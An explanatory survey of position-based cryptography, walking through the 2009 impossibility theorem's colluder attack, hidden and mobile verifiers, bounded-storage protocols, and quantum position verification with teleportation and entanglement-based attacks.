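Two copies would be enough in this example. A copy at (4, 0) is 4 km from the first verifier and 6 km from the second. It can answer both because it is closer to each of them than (4, 4) is. The other copy sits beside the third verifier. Adding verifiers doesn't necessarily force the attacker to add copies. A device just east of the false position is closer than that position to almost every verifier on the eastern side, and a device just west of it can answer the rest.

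### A reply that depends on every verifier

The verifiers could try to prevent this by splitting one challenge into parts. Each verifier sends one part in a narrow beam aimed at the claimed position, *P*, timed so that all the parts reach *P* together. The prover combines the parts, for example by hashing them, and immediately sends the result to every verifier. A copy beside one verifier receives only that verifier's part, so it cannot work out the reply alone.

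But the copies have time to pass the parts to one another. When the prover is honest, a part travels from one verifier to *P*, and the reply that depends on it travels from *P* to another verifier. Colluders can send the part straight from the first verifier's neighbourhood to the second's, and this direct path is never longer than the path through *P*. The path from (10, 0) to (0, 10) through *P* at (4, 4) is 14.42 km and the direct path is 14.14 km, so the colluders have 0.9 microseconds to spare. From (10, 0) to (0, 0), the path through *P* is 12.87 km and the direct path is 10 km, so they have 9.6 microseconds.

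The 2009 theorem extends this observation to every possible protocol, whatever its messages contain and however many rounds it has.

### The Vanilla model and the theorem

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) asks whether a device's position could serve as a credential, like a key or a fingerprint. Bank customers already trust the teller behind the bulletproof window because of where that person is, without asking for identification. A digital equivalent would be a message from the Pentagon that only someone inside a certain military base in South Korea could read, even if an enemy had stolen the base's keys.

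Their *Vanilla model* is the setting in which position is the only credential and colluders communicate secretly at the speed of light. In more detail:

- Verifiers stand at fixed points that enclose *P*. They can coordinate secretly before, during and after the protocol.
- Messages travel at the speed of light. A sender can broadcast in all directions or transmit in a chosen direction only.
- The honest prover has no key, password or special hardware that the attackers lack.
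- The attackers can have many devices, anywhere except at *P*, with a covert link between them.
- Everyone knows the protocol and where the verifiers are, and the attackers know which position they have to fake.

*Position-Based Cryptography* (Helbing and Kuipers, 2014), a student project that reviews these results, defines a protocol as secure if the verifiers always accept an honest prover at *P* and have only a negligible chance of accepting when no device is at *P*. Chandran and his co-authors proved that no protocol in the Vanilla model is secure in this sense. Their proof is an explicit attack that always succeeds.

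### The proof

Let *r* be a distance shorter than the one from *P* to the nearest verifier, and let α be the time light takes to cover it. For two colluders *m* and *m*′, let dist(*m*, *m*′) be the time light takes to travel between them. The attack has five steps:

1. The colluders imagine a sphere of radius *r* around *P*. Wherever the straight line from a verifier to *P* crosses the sphere, they place a device. Verifiers in the same direction from *P* share one device.
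2. Each device listens only to the verifiers in its own direction. It receives everything they send to *P*, even in a narrow beam, because it is standing in the way.
3. When device *m* hears a message, it waits for 2α − dist(*m*, *m*′) and then sends a copy to device *m*′. It does this for every other device, and keeps its own copy aside for 2α.
4. Every device runs the honest prover's program, treating each message as if it had arrived only after this delay.
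5. When the program produces a reply, each device sends it only to the verifiers in its own direction.

The copy for *m*′ waits for 2α − dist(*m*, *m*′) and travels for dist(*m*, *m*′), so every device has the message exactly 2α after *m* first received it. An honest prover at *P* would have received it α after *m* did, because *m* is a distance *r* in front of *P*. Every device therefore gets every message exactly α later than the honest prover would have, in the same order and with the same gaps, and all the devices run the same program with that delay.

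Suppose the honest prover would send a reply at time *t*, and the reply would take a time *T* to reach a certain verifier. The colluder in that direction sends the same reply at *t* + α. It is closer to the verifier by a distance *r*, so its signal needs only *T* − α, and the arrival time is

(*t* + α) + (*T* − α) = *t* + *T*.

The colluding prover's reply arrives exactly when an honest reply would, and from the right direction, so measuring the angle of arrival does not help the verifier.

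The waiting time in step 3 is never negative, because two points on a sphere are at most a diameter apart and dist(*m*, *m*′) is therefore at most 2α. If the program needs random numbers, the colluders can agree on a list in advance so that all their copies make the same choices.

The result also rules out most other uses of position as a credential. For example, Chandran and colleagues point out that verifiers in this model cannot agree on a secret key with whoever is at *P*.

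### An example on a line

In this example, verifier A is at 0 km, verifier B is at 1,000 km, and *P* is at 400 km. The colluders choose a radius of 100 km and place their devices at 300 and 500 km, so α is 0.333 milliseconds. The verifiers want both halves of a challenge to reach *P* at 2 milliseconds, so B sends its half at time 0 and A sends its half at 0.667 milliseconds. The table gives all times in milliseconds.

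| Event | Honest prover at 400 km | Colluder at 300 km | Colluder at 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's half arrives | 2.000 | 1.667 | 2.333 (forwarded) |
| B's half arrives | 2.000 | 2.333 (forwarded) | 1.667 |
| Device sends the reply | 2.000 | 2.333 | 2.333 |
| Reply reaches A | 3.333 | 3.333 | none sent |
| Reply reaches B | 4.000 | none sent | 4.000 |

Both colluders have the complete challenge 0.333 milliseconds later than an honest prover at *P* would, but each is 100 km closer than *P* to the verifier it answers, so its reply arrives when the honest prover's would. A measures a round trip of 2.667 milliseconds, which corresponds to 400 km, and B measures 4 milliseconds, or 600 km. Both distances are correct for a device at *P*, although no device is there.

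The colluders here are on opposite sides of *P*, so a message between them takes the full 2α to arrive and they have to forward each one immediately. If two verifiers were at right angles as seen from *P*, their colluders would be only 141 km apart and would wait 0.195 milliseconds before forwarding.

The colluders could use any radius below 400 km. At 399 km, one device would be 1 km from A and the other 799 km from A. The devices don't need to be equally far from *P*, since each can delay running the program by its own travel time to *P*. Placing them on a sphere gives them all the same delay, which keeps the proof short.

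### What the colluders need

In the proof, any colluder can run the prover's program because the program uses nothing that the colluders lack. A password or an ordinary software key doesn't change this if its owner can copy it to every device. If the key exists only in the colluder's device at 300 km, that device can answer A on time, but its reply to B has to cover 700 km and arrives at 4.667 milliseconds, which is 0.667 milliseconds too late. B then calculates a distance of 700 km, the keyed device's true distance. Chandran and colleagues mention tamper-proof hardware that nobody can clone as a solution, but set it aside because they wanted position to be the only credential. Radio fingerprinting, which mobile-phone operators use to catch cloned handsets, also gives the honest prover something that the colluders lack.

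The colluders also have to keep each message while sending copies elsewhere. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues explain in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) that the attack relies heavily on both storing and copying messages. It fails if the messages are too large to store, and runs into difficulty if they are quantum signals, which the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying.

The covert link has to be as fast as the verifiers' signals. With three verifiers spaced evenly around *P*, two colluders are 1.73*r* apart. If the verifiers use radio and the colluders are linked by optical fibre, a signal between two colluders takes 2.6α, but only 2α is available. The colluders' replies are therefore 0.6α late, and *P* seems about 0.3*r* too far from each verifier. With a tolerance of 3 m, the attack still works if the colluders are within 10 m of *P*, but not if they are kilometres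 away.

However, a slow link between colluders protects the verifiers only if the verifiers transmit in narrow beams. If they broadcast, a colluder between one verifier and *P* hears all the other verifiers directly, early enough to answer on time, and needs no link. A slow link also doesn't protect the verifiers if their own messages travel through fibre and their time limits allow for the slower signal.

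Helbing and Kuipers assume that everyone computes instantly, but the attack only requires the colluders to compute as fast as the honest prover. If the program takes 1 millisecond on every device, the colluders are still exactly α late. The time their equipment needs to receive and forward a message can expose them. On a line they have no time to spare, so a forwarding delay of 100 nanoseconds makes *P* appear 15 m farther away. If the verifiers allow for a slow prover, though, the colluders can use faster hardware and forward messages in the time they save. For example, if a protocol allows 1 millisecond for a calculation that the colluders can do in half that time, they have 0.5 milliseconds left for forwarding.

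The attack Chandran and colleagues describe needs one device for each direction in which there is a verifier. They note that the theorem still holds with a limit on the number of colluders, as long as the limit can grow with the number of verifiers. A fixed limit of, say, three devices could make position verification possible with enough verifiers, but in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017), Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues called such a limit unrealistic because wireless devices are small and cheap. A more plausible assumption is that an attacker can't put a device in a particular place, such as between *P* and a verifier inside the same guarded building.

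### Harder problems, more rounds, more verifiers

Most cryptography relies on problems that an attacker can't solve in a reasonable time, such as forging a signature without the private key. That approach fails here because the colluders don't have to solve anything that the honest prover doesn't. Each colluder does as much computing as one honest prover and forwards some messages. Chandran and colleagues prove the theorem for parties with unlimited computing power, and also for when only the verifiers have it and everyone else is limited to practical computation. *Private proofs of when and where* (2026) notes that colluders can fake any classical protocol efficiently, even under the usual assumptions about hard problems.

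Extra rounds help only against an attacker who has to guess, which the colluders do not. After the first round, the verifiers have received the correct replies at the correct times, so they send the same second-round messages they would send to an honest prover. The colluders delay these messages in the same way and again answer on time. This works in every later round too, so the colluders succeed with certainty however many rounds the protocol has.

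For each added verifier, the attacker needs at most one more device, and none if the new verifier is in the same direction from *P* as an existing one. In 2026, Agaram, Spooner and Zheng, in *Quantum Advantage in Proof Systems Without Entanglement*, described geometrically when timing can restrain colluders at all, in a setting that may include several honest provers. Around each verifier they draw a ball that just reaches the nearest honest prover. If every two balls meet, colluders stationed beside the verifiers can copy and share all the messages in time, so the verifiers can check only what they could check by questioning a single prover who hears everything. When there is only one honest prover, at *P*, every ball reaches *P*, so the balls always meet. Timing can force two answers to be independent only if two of the balls are completely separate, which requires honest provers in at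 least two places.

### Hidden and moving verifiers

The colluders in the proof know where every verifier is. In *Secure Location Verification with Hidden and Mobile Base Stations* (2008), Čapkun, Rasmussen and colleagues had already proposed hiding this information from attackers. Even earlier, Čapkun and Hubaux had suggested that moving verifiers might prevent the cloning attack.

A hidden verifier listens but never transmits, so its signals can't give it away. In the version that Helbing and Kuipers analyse, a device announces its position by radio and ultrasound at the same moment. The sound arrives later, so the hidden verifier can calculate the distance from the gap and compare it with the announced position. A cheat can fake the right gap for a verifier whose position it knows by sending the two signals at different times. For a hidden verifier it has to rely on luck. If the verifier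 is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius *R*, and the cheat's signals would fit a verifier at distance *d* with a tolerance of Δ, Helbing and Kuipers put its chance of success at

(6*d*²Δ + 2Δ³)/*R*³.

With *R* = 500 m, *d* = 250 m and Δ = 2.5 m, that is about 0.75%.

Chandran and colleagues replied in the full version of their paper with a way to find the hidden verifier. The attackers place three devices inside the area, not all on one line. Each device announces its true position, but transmits only into half of the directions in which the hidden verifier could be. The system accepts the announcement only if the hidden verifier hears it, so the result shows which half the verifier is in. The device then divides that half in the same way. On flat ground, 13 announcements from one device narrow the direction to a strip less than 1 m wide at a distance of 1 km. The verifier is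 where the strips from two devices cross. The third device is needed if the verifier lies on the line through the other two. Once the attackers know the verifier's position, they can add a device in that direction and carry out the attack from the theorem.

This search works only if the attackers learn whether each announcement succeeded. They will if the system opens a door or grants access to a printer, but a system that only records positions can keep its results secret. Limiting the number of attempts is less effective. Colluders can pool their attempts under a per-device limit, and they can use up a shared limit and lock out honest users. A hidden verifier can therefore be useful in a system that never reveals its results, but only until somebody finds the verifier.

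When the verifier moves, the colluders don't know which line to stand on. The verifier sends a challenge from one place, tells the prover how long to hold the reply, and receives the reply somewhere else. To fake a reply, the colluders form a ring around *P*. Each waits as long as light takes to cross the ring's diameter, then transmits into its own sector. A verifier that isn't exactly in line with a colluder and *P* receives the reply slightly late, but accepts it if the error is within its tolerance.

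Helbing and Kuipers consider a verifier that moves at random within 500 m of *P*, stays at least 50 m away from it, and tolerates an error of 2.5 m. The colluders need 11 devices to keep the error within this limit. They fail only when the verifier is in one of the gaps between sectors, close to the ring, so they succeed about 91% of the time. If 20 verifiers move independently, the chance of fooling all of them drops to 15%, and with 50 verifiers it falls below 1%. Helbing and Kuipers give 12% and 44 verifiers, apparently because they rounded 0.91 down to 0.9. Expanding the area to a radius of 2,000 m raises the colluders' chance against one verifier to 98%.

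If the verifiers' timing were more accurate, the ring would need more colluders. Their number grows roughly with the square root of the improvement, so reducing the tolerance from 2.5 m to 2.5 cm would require about 105 devices instead of 11. Many moving verifiers with precise clocks could therefore make this attack impractical, but they couldn't rule it out. The calculation also assumes that no verifier ever comes within 50 m of *P*. Helbing and Kuipers justify this assumption by noting that a verifier that could go to *P* could look to see whether anyone was there.

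### One device or several

If the verifiers enclose *P*, they lie in at least two directions from it, so the theorem's attack takes at least two colluders. Čapkun and Hubaux's guarantee for a lone prover inside the triangle therefore still holds. Rafail Ostrovsky, one of the four cryptographers who proved the theorem, told IT World Canada that there were hundreds of papers on secure positioning, "but we proved none of these methods work". That is fair if an attacker can place several devices that share every credential, but many of those methods are meant to be secure only against a single dishonest device, which could not carry out the attack.

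A lone device can carry out the theorem's attack only if all the verifiers are in the same direction from *P*. The device can then be placed between the verifiers and *P* and delay its replies, which is how a prover outside the triangle can cheat.

The colluders can't break an individual distance bound either. When A measures a round trip of 2.667 milliseconds, some device is within 400 km of it, and when B measures 4 milliseconds, some device is within 600 km. But the verifiers can't conclude that it is the same device. In the triangle example, the three distance bounds put a lone device at (4, 4), but colluders can use a different device for each verifier, one within 5.66 km of the first and one within 7.21 km of each of the other two.

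Verifiers can exploit this by moving closer to *P*. If a verifier stands 50 m from *P* and receives an answer as quickly as it would from *P*, some device must be within 50 m of the verifier and therefore within 100 m of *P*. Colluders can still make that device appear to be exactly at *P*.

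## Positioning against attackers with limited memory

The attack on the Vanilla model requires colluders to store each message until messages from other directions arrive. Chandran and colleagues proposed preventing this by having the verifiers broadcast more random data than the colluders can store. As long as the colluders' memory is limited in this way, the protocol is secure against any number of them, even with unlimited computing power, and the prover still needs no key.

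### A limit on what the colluders can keep

The idea comes from the *bounded storage model*, which Ueli Maurer introduced in 1992. A long random string passes everyone once, and nobody can store all of it. In the closely related *bounded retrieval model*, someone may store the whole string, but an attacker can extract only part of it. Chandran and colleagues use the term "bounded storage" in their 2009 conference paper, because the verifiers don't have to store the strings either, and "bounded retrieval" in the full version.

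If the string is *n* bits long, the colluders together can store at most β*n* bits of information about it, where β is a fraction below 1. They can compute anything from the string as it passes, provided the result fits within this limit. Whatever they forward to one another also counts towards the limit, because otherwise two colluders could keep the whole string without using any memory, by sending it back and forth.

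The string must also be unpredictable, which cryptographers measure by its *min-entropy*. If the most likely value has probability *p*, the min-entropy is −log₂ *p* bits. A string of 1,000 fair coin flips has 1,000 bits of min-entropy. If each bit is instead 1 with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the most likely string is all 1s, with probability 0.7^1000, and the min-entropy is only 515 bits. Dividing by the length gives the *min-entropy rate*, here 0.515.

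Chandran and colleagues require a min-entropy rate of δ + β, with δ greater than zero. Storing β*n* bits about the string typically removes at most about β*n* bits of min-entropy, so about δ*n* bits remain. If the colluders can store 300 bits about the 1,000-bit biased string, β is 0.3, δ is 0.215, and about 215 bits of min-entropy remain.

### The protocol on a line

Verifiers A and B stand on either side of the claimed position, *P*.

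1. A picks a short random key, *K*, and sends it to B over their private link.
2. A broadcasts a long random string, *X*, and B broadcasts *K*. They time the broadcasts to reach *P* together, at time *T*.
3. The prover computes a short value, *y*, from *X* and *K*, and immediately sends it to A.
4. A accepts if *y* is correct and arrives when a reply from *P* would.

The simplest way to compute *y* is to treat *K* as a list of positions in *X* and return the bits there. The prover only has to record those bits. A knows *K* in advance, so it can record the same bits while transmitting *X* and doesn't have to store the rest.

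As in the earlier example, A is at 0 km, B is at 1,000 km, *P* is at 400 km, and the colluders are at 300 and 500 km. The table gives times in milliseconds relative to *T*.

| Event | Prover at 400 km | Colluder at 300 km | Colluder at 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* arrives | 0 | −0.333 | +0.333 |
| *K* arrives | 0 | +0.333 | −0.333 |
| Latest time to send *y* to A | 0 | +0.333 | −0.333 |

The colluder at 300 km receives *K* just in time to answer, but *X* passed it 0.667 milliseconds earlier, when it couldn't yet know which bits to keep. The colluder at 500 km knows which bits to keep, but *X* reaches it 0.667 milliseconds after its deadline for answering.

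The proof generalises this. At time *T*, the colluders on A's side have seen *X* but not *K*, so their stored information, *S*, depends on *X* alone and is at most β*n* bits long. Anything the colluders on B's side later learn about *X* will reach A too late, so the colluders must work out *y* from *S* and *K*. Chandran and colleagues compute *y* with an *entropy generator*, a function whose output retains at least ψ bits of min-entropy for someone who has only *S* and *K*, up to a statistical error of ε. The colluders' chance of guessing *y* is at most ε + 2^−ψ, which is negligible if the key is long enough.

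If the colluders can store half of a fair random string, they could keep every second bit and guess the rest, so each answer would be right with probability 3/4. With ideal lossy compression, they could do better by storing a description of a string that agrees with *X* in about 89% of positions. To keep that strategy's chance of success below one in a million, *K* has to list 119 positions. Each position in a string of a trillion bits takes 40 bits to specify, so *K* is still under 5,000 bits long.

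### Four verifiers in space

In three dimensions, four verifiers form a triangular pyramid around *P*. The first sends a key, *K*₁, and the others send long strings *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃. All four broadcasts reach *P* at time *T*, and the prover computes

*K*₂ = PRG(*X*₁, *K*₁), *K*₃ = PRG(*X*₂, *K*₂), *K*₄ = PRG(*X*₃, *K*₃).

The prover broadcasts *K*₄, and every verifier checks the value and its arrival time. PRG is a pseudorandom generator whose output looks almost uniformly random to anyone who has the key but has stored only β*n* bits about the string. The entropy generator's weaker guarantee isn't enough here because each output serves as the next key.

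Any point other than *P* is farther than *P* from at least one verifier, which is also why verifiable multilateration works. Therefore, no colluder can have received all four broadcasts by time *T*. A colluder that receives the last broadcast after *T* can answer the fourth verifier on time only if it is closer to that verifier than *P* is. In that case, *X*₃ passed the colluder before at least one of the other broadcasts arrived, so the colluder had to decide what to keep of *X*₃ without knowing *K*₃.

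The verifiers also have to know the right answer. The third verifier can't compute *K*₃ from *X*₂ without *K*₂, which depends on the second verifier's string. The verifiers could store all the strings and compute the answer later, but they would then need the memory that the colluders are assumed to lack.

To avoid this, they choose all four keys beforehand and share them privately. As the second verifier sends *X*₁, it computes PRG(*X*₁, *K*₁) and also broadcasts

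*K*₂′ = PRG(*X*₁, *K*₁) XOR *K*₂.

The prover XORs the broadcast value with the generator's output to recover *K*₂. Without that output, the value reveals nothing about the key. The third and fourth verifiers broadcast *K*₃ and *K*₄ masked in the same way, so all four verifiers know in advance what reply to expect.

### Agreeing on a key

Brody and colleagues note that a location check alone has limited practical use because it doesn't guarantee that later messages come from the same device. The verifiers therefore need to agree on a secret key with the device at *P*. Chandran and colleagues show how to combine their location check with an ordinary key exchange such as Diffie–Hellman. This works anywhere inside the pyramid, but the key is secure only if the attackers can't solve the mathematical problem the exchange relies on.

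Deriving the key from the random strings avoids that assumption but is harder, because the key must stay secret even after the deadline for the location check has passed. In the example on a line, the colluder at 500 km can compute *y* 0.333 milliseconds after *T*. That is too late to fool A, but if *y* were the secret key, the colluder would know it.

The solution on a line is for both verifiers to send long strings. A sends *K*₁ and *X*₂, and B sends *X*₁. The prover computes *K*₂ = PRG(*X*₁, *K*₁) and then the shared key, *K*₃ = PRG(*X*₂, *K*₂). Colluders on A's side can compute *K*₂ once *X*₁ arrives, but by then *X*₂ has passed. Colluders on B's side see *X*₁ pass before *K*₁ arrives.

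In two or three dimensions, the signals may meet again at a second point. In the earlier triangle example, signals timed to meet at (0.84, 0.84) meet again at (−13.70, −13.70). A device there can compute the key just as the honest prover does. Signals that meet at (4, 4) have no second meeting point, so the verifiers can use that position. Chandran and colleagues exclude positions with a second meeting point, and in their worked examples, most of the pyramid remained usable.

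Colluders at several points can also pool what they learn at different times. Chandran and colleagues found an attack of this kind on a version with four long strings and prevented it by adding a fifth.

### How much data the verifiers would have to send

Chandran and colleagues considered the storage limit plausible because the data passes at high speed and the verifiers can broadcast on several frequencies at once. A year later, in a paper with Buhrman and others, three of the four researchers called the setting "relatively hard to justify in practice".

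The necessary data rate supports the later view. A colluder on A's side, at distance *r* from *P*, only needs to store *X* until *K* arrives, a delay of 2*r*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. Transmitting for longer doesn't help the verifiers. The prover needs *K* by the time *X* begins, because otherwise it would have to store *X* too, and so the colluder also has *K* for most of a long transmission. The verifiers therefore have to send more data during the delay than the colluder can store.

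| Colluder's distance from *P* | Delay | Memory needed at 100 gigabits per second | Data rate needed to fill 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.67 μs | 8.3 kilobytes | 12 million terabits per second |
| 10 km | 67 μs | 0.83 megabytes | 120,000 terabits per second |
| 1,000 km | 6.7 ms | 83 megabytes | 1,200 terabits per second |

A transmitter using every radio frequency up to 300 GHz at 10 bits per second per hertz could send 3 terabits per second. Even against a colluder 1,000 km away, the verifiers would need 400 times that rate. They could also send *X* too fast to record, rather than make it too long to store, but the limit on recording speed applies to all the colluders combined, and a state could set up a separate receiver for each frequency.

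The assumption becomes less realistic as memory gets cheaper, a point *Quantum Cryptography Beyond Quantum Key Distribution* (2015) makes about bounded storage in general. The colluders may not need digital memory at all. In *Quantum position verification in the random oracle model*, Unruh objects that the ban on forwarding may be hard to enforce because a mirror can forward a signal. A 13 km spool of optical fibre would also provide the delay that a colluder 10 km from *P* needs.

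The verifiers' clocks must agree closely, which verifiable multilateration doesn't require. If *K* reaches *P* 1 microsecond before *X*, a colluder up to 150 m away on A's side also receives *K* before *X* and can pick out the right bits without storing *X*. If *K* is late, the honest prover has to store *X* until *K* arrives.

Over the internet, the verifiers must also tolerate variable delays. If they accept replies 10 milliseconds late, a device up to 1,500 km from *P* on B's side can wait for both broadcasts and answer correctly with no extra memory. Routers also store packets before forwarding them, and packets travel to a network address, not through a chosen point in space.

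The basic protocol assumes that devices read and compute instantly. The assumption is particularly strong in three dimensions, where all the strings arrive together but the prover needs *K*₂ to know what to read from *X*₂. Chandran and colleagues say that their full version removes the assumption, but *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (2026) says that all earlier work on position-based cryptography makes it.

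### A barrier from communication complexity

Besides limiting the colluders' memory, the security proofs assume that a colluder who receives several strings at once can compute functions of each string separately, but not a joint function, such as the XOR of two entire strings. Chandran and colleagues left open whether this restriction could be removed. Brody and colleagues linked this problem to *communication complexity*, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something when each has only part of the input.

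They used the *number on the forehead* setting, in which each player sees every input except their own. A colluder away from *P* is similarly limited, because at least one string reaches it late.

Suppose three verifiers are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with 10 km sides, and *P* is at the centre. The verifiers send their strings simultaneously. A colluder at the midpoint of each side hears the strings from the two verifiers on that side after 16.7 microseconds and broadcasts a short message about the pair. After 33.3 microseconds, a colluder beside each verifier has the messages from the two nearest midpoints. By then it has also heard the other two verifiers' strings directly, so it can compute the third message itself. The verifiers expect the answer after 38.5 microseconds, so the colluders have 5 microseconds to spare.

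The colluders therefore succeed if three players could compute the answer by each sending one short message. A secure protocol needs a function that forces those messages to be long, in proportion to *n*. But an honest prover should have to read only a few bits of each string, and players who take turns could compute such a function with short messages. For example, one who sees *K*₁ and *X*₁ could announce *K*₂, and another could use it to announce *K*₃. Finding a function that needs long messages in one round but only short ones over several is a long-standing open problem. Brody and colleagues showed that proving this kind of protocol secure without the restriction would solve that problem, though they did not break the 2009 protocol.

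They also proposed two ways around the barrier. In one, a single verifier sends a long string and the others send short random values. The prover hashes the short values together to learn which bits of the long string to return. The proof allows joint functions but treats the hash function as perfectly random.

The other design doesn't need that assumption. The prover computes the *generalised inner product* of the strings by multiplying their first entries together, then their second entries, and so on, and adding up the products. It must read every string in full but needs to remember only a running total. The verifiers can avoid storing the strings by generating them from short seeds, but security then depends on limits on the attackers' computing power as well as their memory.

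Alexandru (2021), in *Secure localization literature review*, lists later protocols that can handle several provers at once and check whether devices are within an area. *Universally composable secure positioning in the bounded retrieval model* proposes a one-dimensional protocol designed to stay secure when it runs alongside other protocols. These protocols still assume that attackers can retrieve only a limited amount of data.

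Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Deterministic Lifting Theorems for One-Way Number-on-Forehead Communication*, constructed a function that requires much more communication to compute in one round than in two. For a fixed number of players, the communication needed grows in proportion to *n* in one round but only logarithmically in two. Their result applies to players who use no randomness and must always be right, whereas colluders can use randomness and an occasional success may be enough for them. This difference matters because Yang and Zhang's method also produces a function that requires a lot of communication without randomness but only a constant amount with it.

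*Randomized Lifting for One-Way Number-on-Forehead Communication* (Wang, 2026) extends the theorem to players who use randomness and sometimes err, but the extended version requires much longer inputs. In one case with three players, two of the inputs are each more than 4,000 bits long, yet the theorem can't prove that the players must send more than about 10 bits. Secure positioning would need a proven minimum proportional to the length of the strings, and colluders who send less would have to fail almost always.

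## Position verification with quantum signals

The attack on the Vanilla model requires colluders to copy the verifiers' messages, and nobody can copy a quantum signal without knowing how the sender prepared it. But in 2010, Buhrman and colleagues found that colluders don't need copies if they share enough quantum entanglement. Researchers have since tried to work out how much entanglement the colluders need.

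### Why nobody can copy an unknown photon

A photon can carry a bit in its *polarisation*, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. The sender uses either the upright setting, where 0° means 0 and 90° means 1, or the diagonal setting, where 45° means 0 and 135° means 1. A receiver who measures in the sender's setting gets the right bit, but measuring in the other setting gives a random bit and destroys the original. Physicists call such a two-state system a *qubit*.

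Write |0⟩ and |1⟩ for the two upright polarisations, and suppose a machine could copy both, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. A 45° photon is an equal combination of the two, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Quantum operations act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine would turn this photon into

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.

Two real copies would instead be

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/2 = (|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2.

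By the *no-cloning theorem*, a machine that copies upright photons fails on diagonal ones. The theorem protects a photon only while its setting is secret, because anyone who knows the setting can measure the bit and prepare any number of identical photons.

In this example, the machine produces an *entangled pair* of photons. If two people each measure one photon using the same setting, they always get the same bit, although neither photon had a definite bit beforehand.

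### A photon from one side, a setting from the other

Adrian Kent considered using quantum signals to verify positions in 2002, under the name "quantum tagging". The simplest scheme on a line has four steps:

1. Verifiers A and B privately agree on a random bit and a random setting.
2. A sends a photon that carries the bit in that setting, and B sends the name of the setting as an ordinary message. Both reach the claimed position, *P*, at time *T*.
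3. The prover measures the photon in the setting it has just received and immediately sends the result to both verifiers.
4. The verifiers accept if both replies are correct and on time.

In the earlier example, A is at 0 km, B at 1,000 km and *P* at 400 km, with colluders at 300 and 500 km. The table gives times in milliseconds relative to *T*.

| Event | Prover at 400 km | Colluder at 300 km | Colluder at 500 km |
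|---|---|---|---|
| Photon arrives | 0 | −0.333 | +0.333, if allowed to pass |
| Setting arrives | 0 | +0.333 | −0.333 |
| Latest time to answer the nearer verifier | 0 | +0.333 | +0.333 |

Both colluders know the setting by their deadlines, but only one of them can have the photon. If that colluder measures it then, the result takes another 0.667 milliseconds to reach the other.

The colluders can still do better than guessing if the one at 300 km measures the photon at 22.5°, halfway between the two settings, and sends the result to the other. The result is right with probability cos²(22.5°), or 85.4%, whichever setting A used. Buhrman and colleagues proved that colluders with no shared entanglement succeed at most about 89% of the time, and a later proof lowered the limit to 85.4%, so this is the best strategy available to them. Their chance of getting every answer right over 88 rounds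 is below one in a million.

Buhrman and colleagues also used the scheme to authenticate messages. To send a 1, the prover answers normally. To send a 0, it sometimes replies "no result". An attacker can easily turn a 1 into a 0 by suppressing replies, but turning a 0 into a 1 requires answers that the attacker doesn't have. The prover therefore encodes its message so that any change to it would require turning many 0s into 1s. The two sides can then use authenticated messages to agree on a secret key by ordinary quantum key distribution.

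### Teleporting the photon

The colluders can break the scheme with a single entangled pair of photons, which they share beforehand, one photon each. They use *quantum teleportation*, which transfers a photon's state to a distant photon without sending anything quantum at the time.

At −0.333 milliseconds, A's photon reaches the colluder at 300 km, who measures it jointly with their half of the pair. The outcome, *k*, is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The photon at 500 km is now in the state of A's original photon, except for a change that depends on *k*:

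| *k* | Bit in the upright setting | Bit in the diagonal setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1 | Flipped | Unchanged |
| 2 | Unchanged | Flipped |
| 3 | Flipped | Flipped |

B's setting also arrives at 500 km at −0.333 milliseconds, so the colluder there can immediately measure in the right setting and get a result that is at worst flipped. The colluders then exchange *k*, the setting and the measured bit. At +0.333 milliseconds both know all three, so they can undo any flip and answer their verifiers on time. No usable information has travelled faster than light, because the measured bit is random to anyone who doesn't know *k*.

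Ruling out such a small amount of entanglement is difficult. Unruh points out that the colluders don't need to store it before the protocol begins, because an additional colluder can create pairs of entangled photons during the run and send one photon to each of the others.

### An attack on every scheme

A more elaborate scheme might require the prover to process several qubits together, in which case the flips introduced by teleportation can spoil the result in a way the colluders can't correct afterwards. Buhrman and colleagues nevertheless showed how to break every such scheme, including those with many rounds. They built on a method by Lev Vaidman in which the colluders teleport the state back and forth many times without waiting to hear each other's outcomes. With enough entangled pairs, one of these attempts almost certainly gives a correctable result, and the colluders learn which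 one through a single exchange of ordinary messages.

The number of pairs in that attack grows doubly exponentially with the size of the quantum input. Salman Beigi and Robert König soon reduced this to exponential growth by using *port-based teleportation*. For ten qubits, ignoring constants, this cuts the number of pairs from roughly 2^(2^10) to 2^10. In port-based teleportation, the state appears, nearly unchanged, at one of many locations called ports. The receiver performs the required operation on every port before knowing which one holds the state, then keeps the right result when the sender's message identifies the port.

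No quantum scheme can be secure against colluders who share unlimited entanglement. A scheme could still be useful if attacking it took far more entanglement than anyone could produce, store and control. According to *Private proofs of when and where*, the central question in the field is whether a scheme can be proved secure against colluders whose entanglement is only polynomial in the size of the problem.

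### Making the colluders use more entanglement

The verifiers can make the attack harder by sending longer classical messages. A sends an *n*-bit string *x* along with the photon, B sends an *n*-bit string *y*, and the prover computes the setting as a public function *f*(*x*, *y*). The colluder at 500 km no longer knows the setting when the teleported photon appears, because *x* has not yet arrived. The honest prover has more bits to process but still measures only one photon. The photon can also travel slowly through ordinary fibre and wait at *P*, since only the classical strings need to arrive at the speed of light.

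For suitable functions, the number of entangled qubits the colluders need grows in proportion to *n*. Escolà-Farràs, Škorić and Speelman (2026), in *Arbitrarily Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification in a Single Execution*, proved such a limit for a version that sends many photons at once. Let *k* be the number of photons that the prover must report receiving, and suppose each colluder holds at most *q* qubits before the strings arrive. If

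4*q* ≤ *n* − *k*/4 − log₂ *n* − 7,

then, when the verifiers tolerate no errors, the colluders pass with probability at most 3 × 0.854^*k*. With 1,000-bit strings and 100 photons, colluders holding up to 239 qubits each would succeed at most about 4 times in 10 million.

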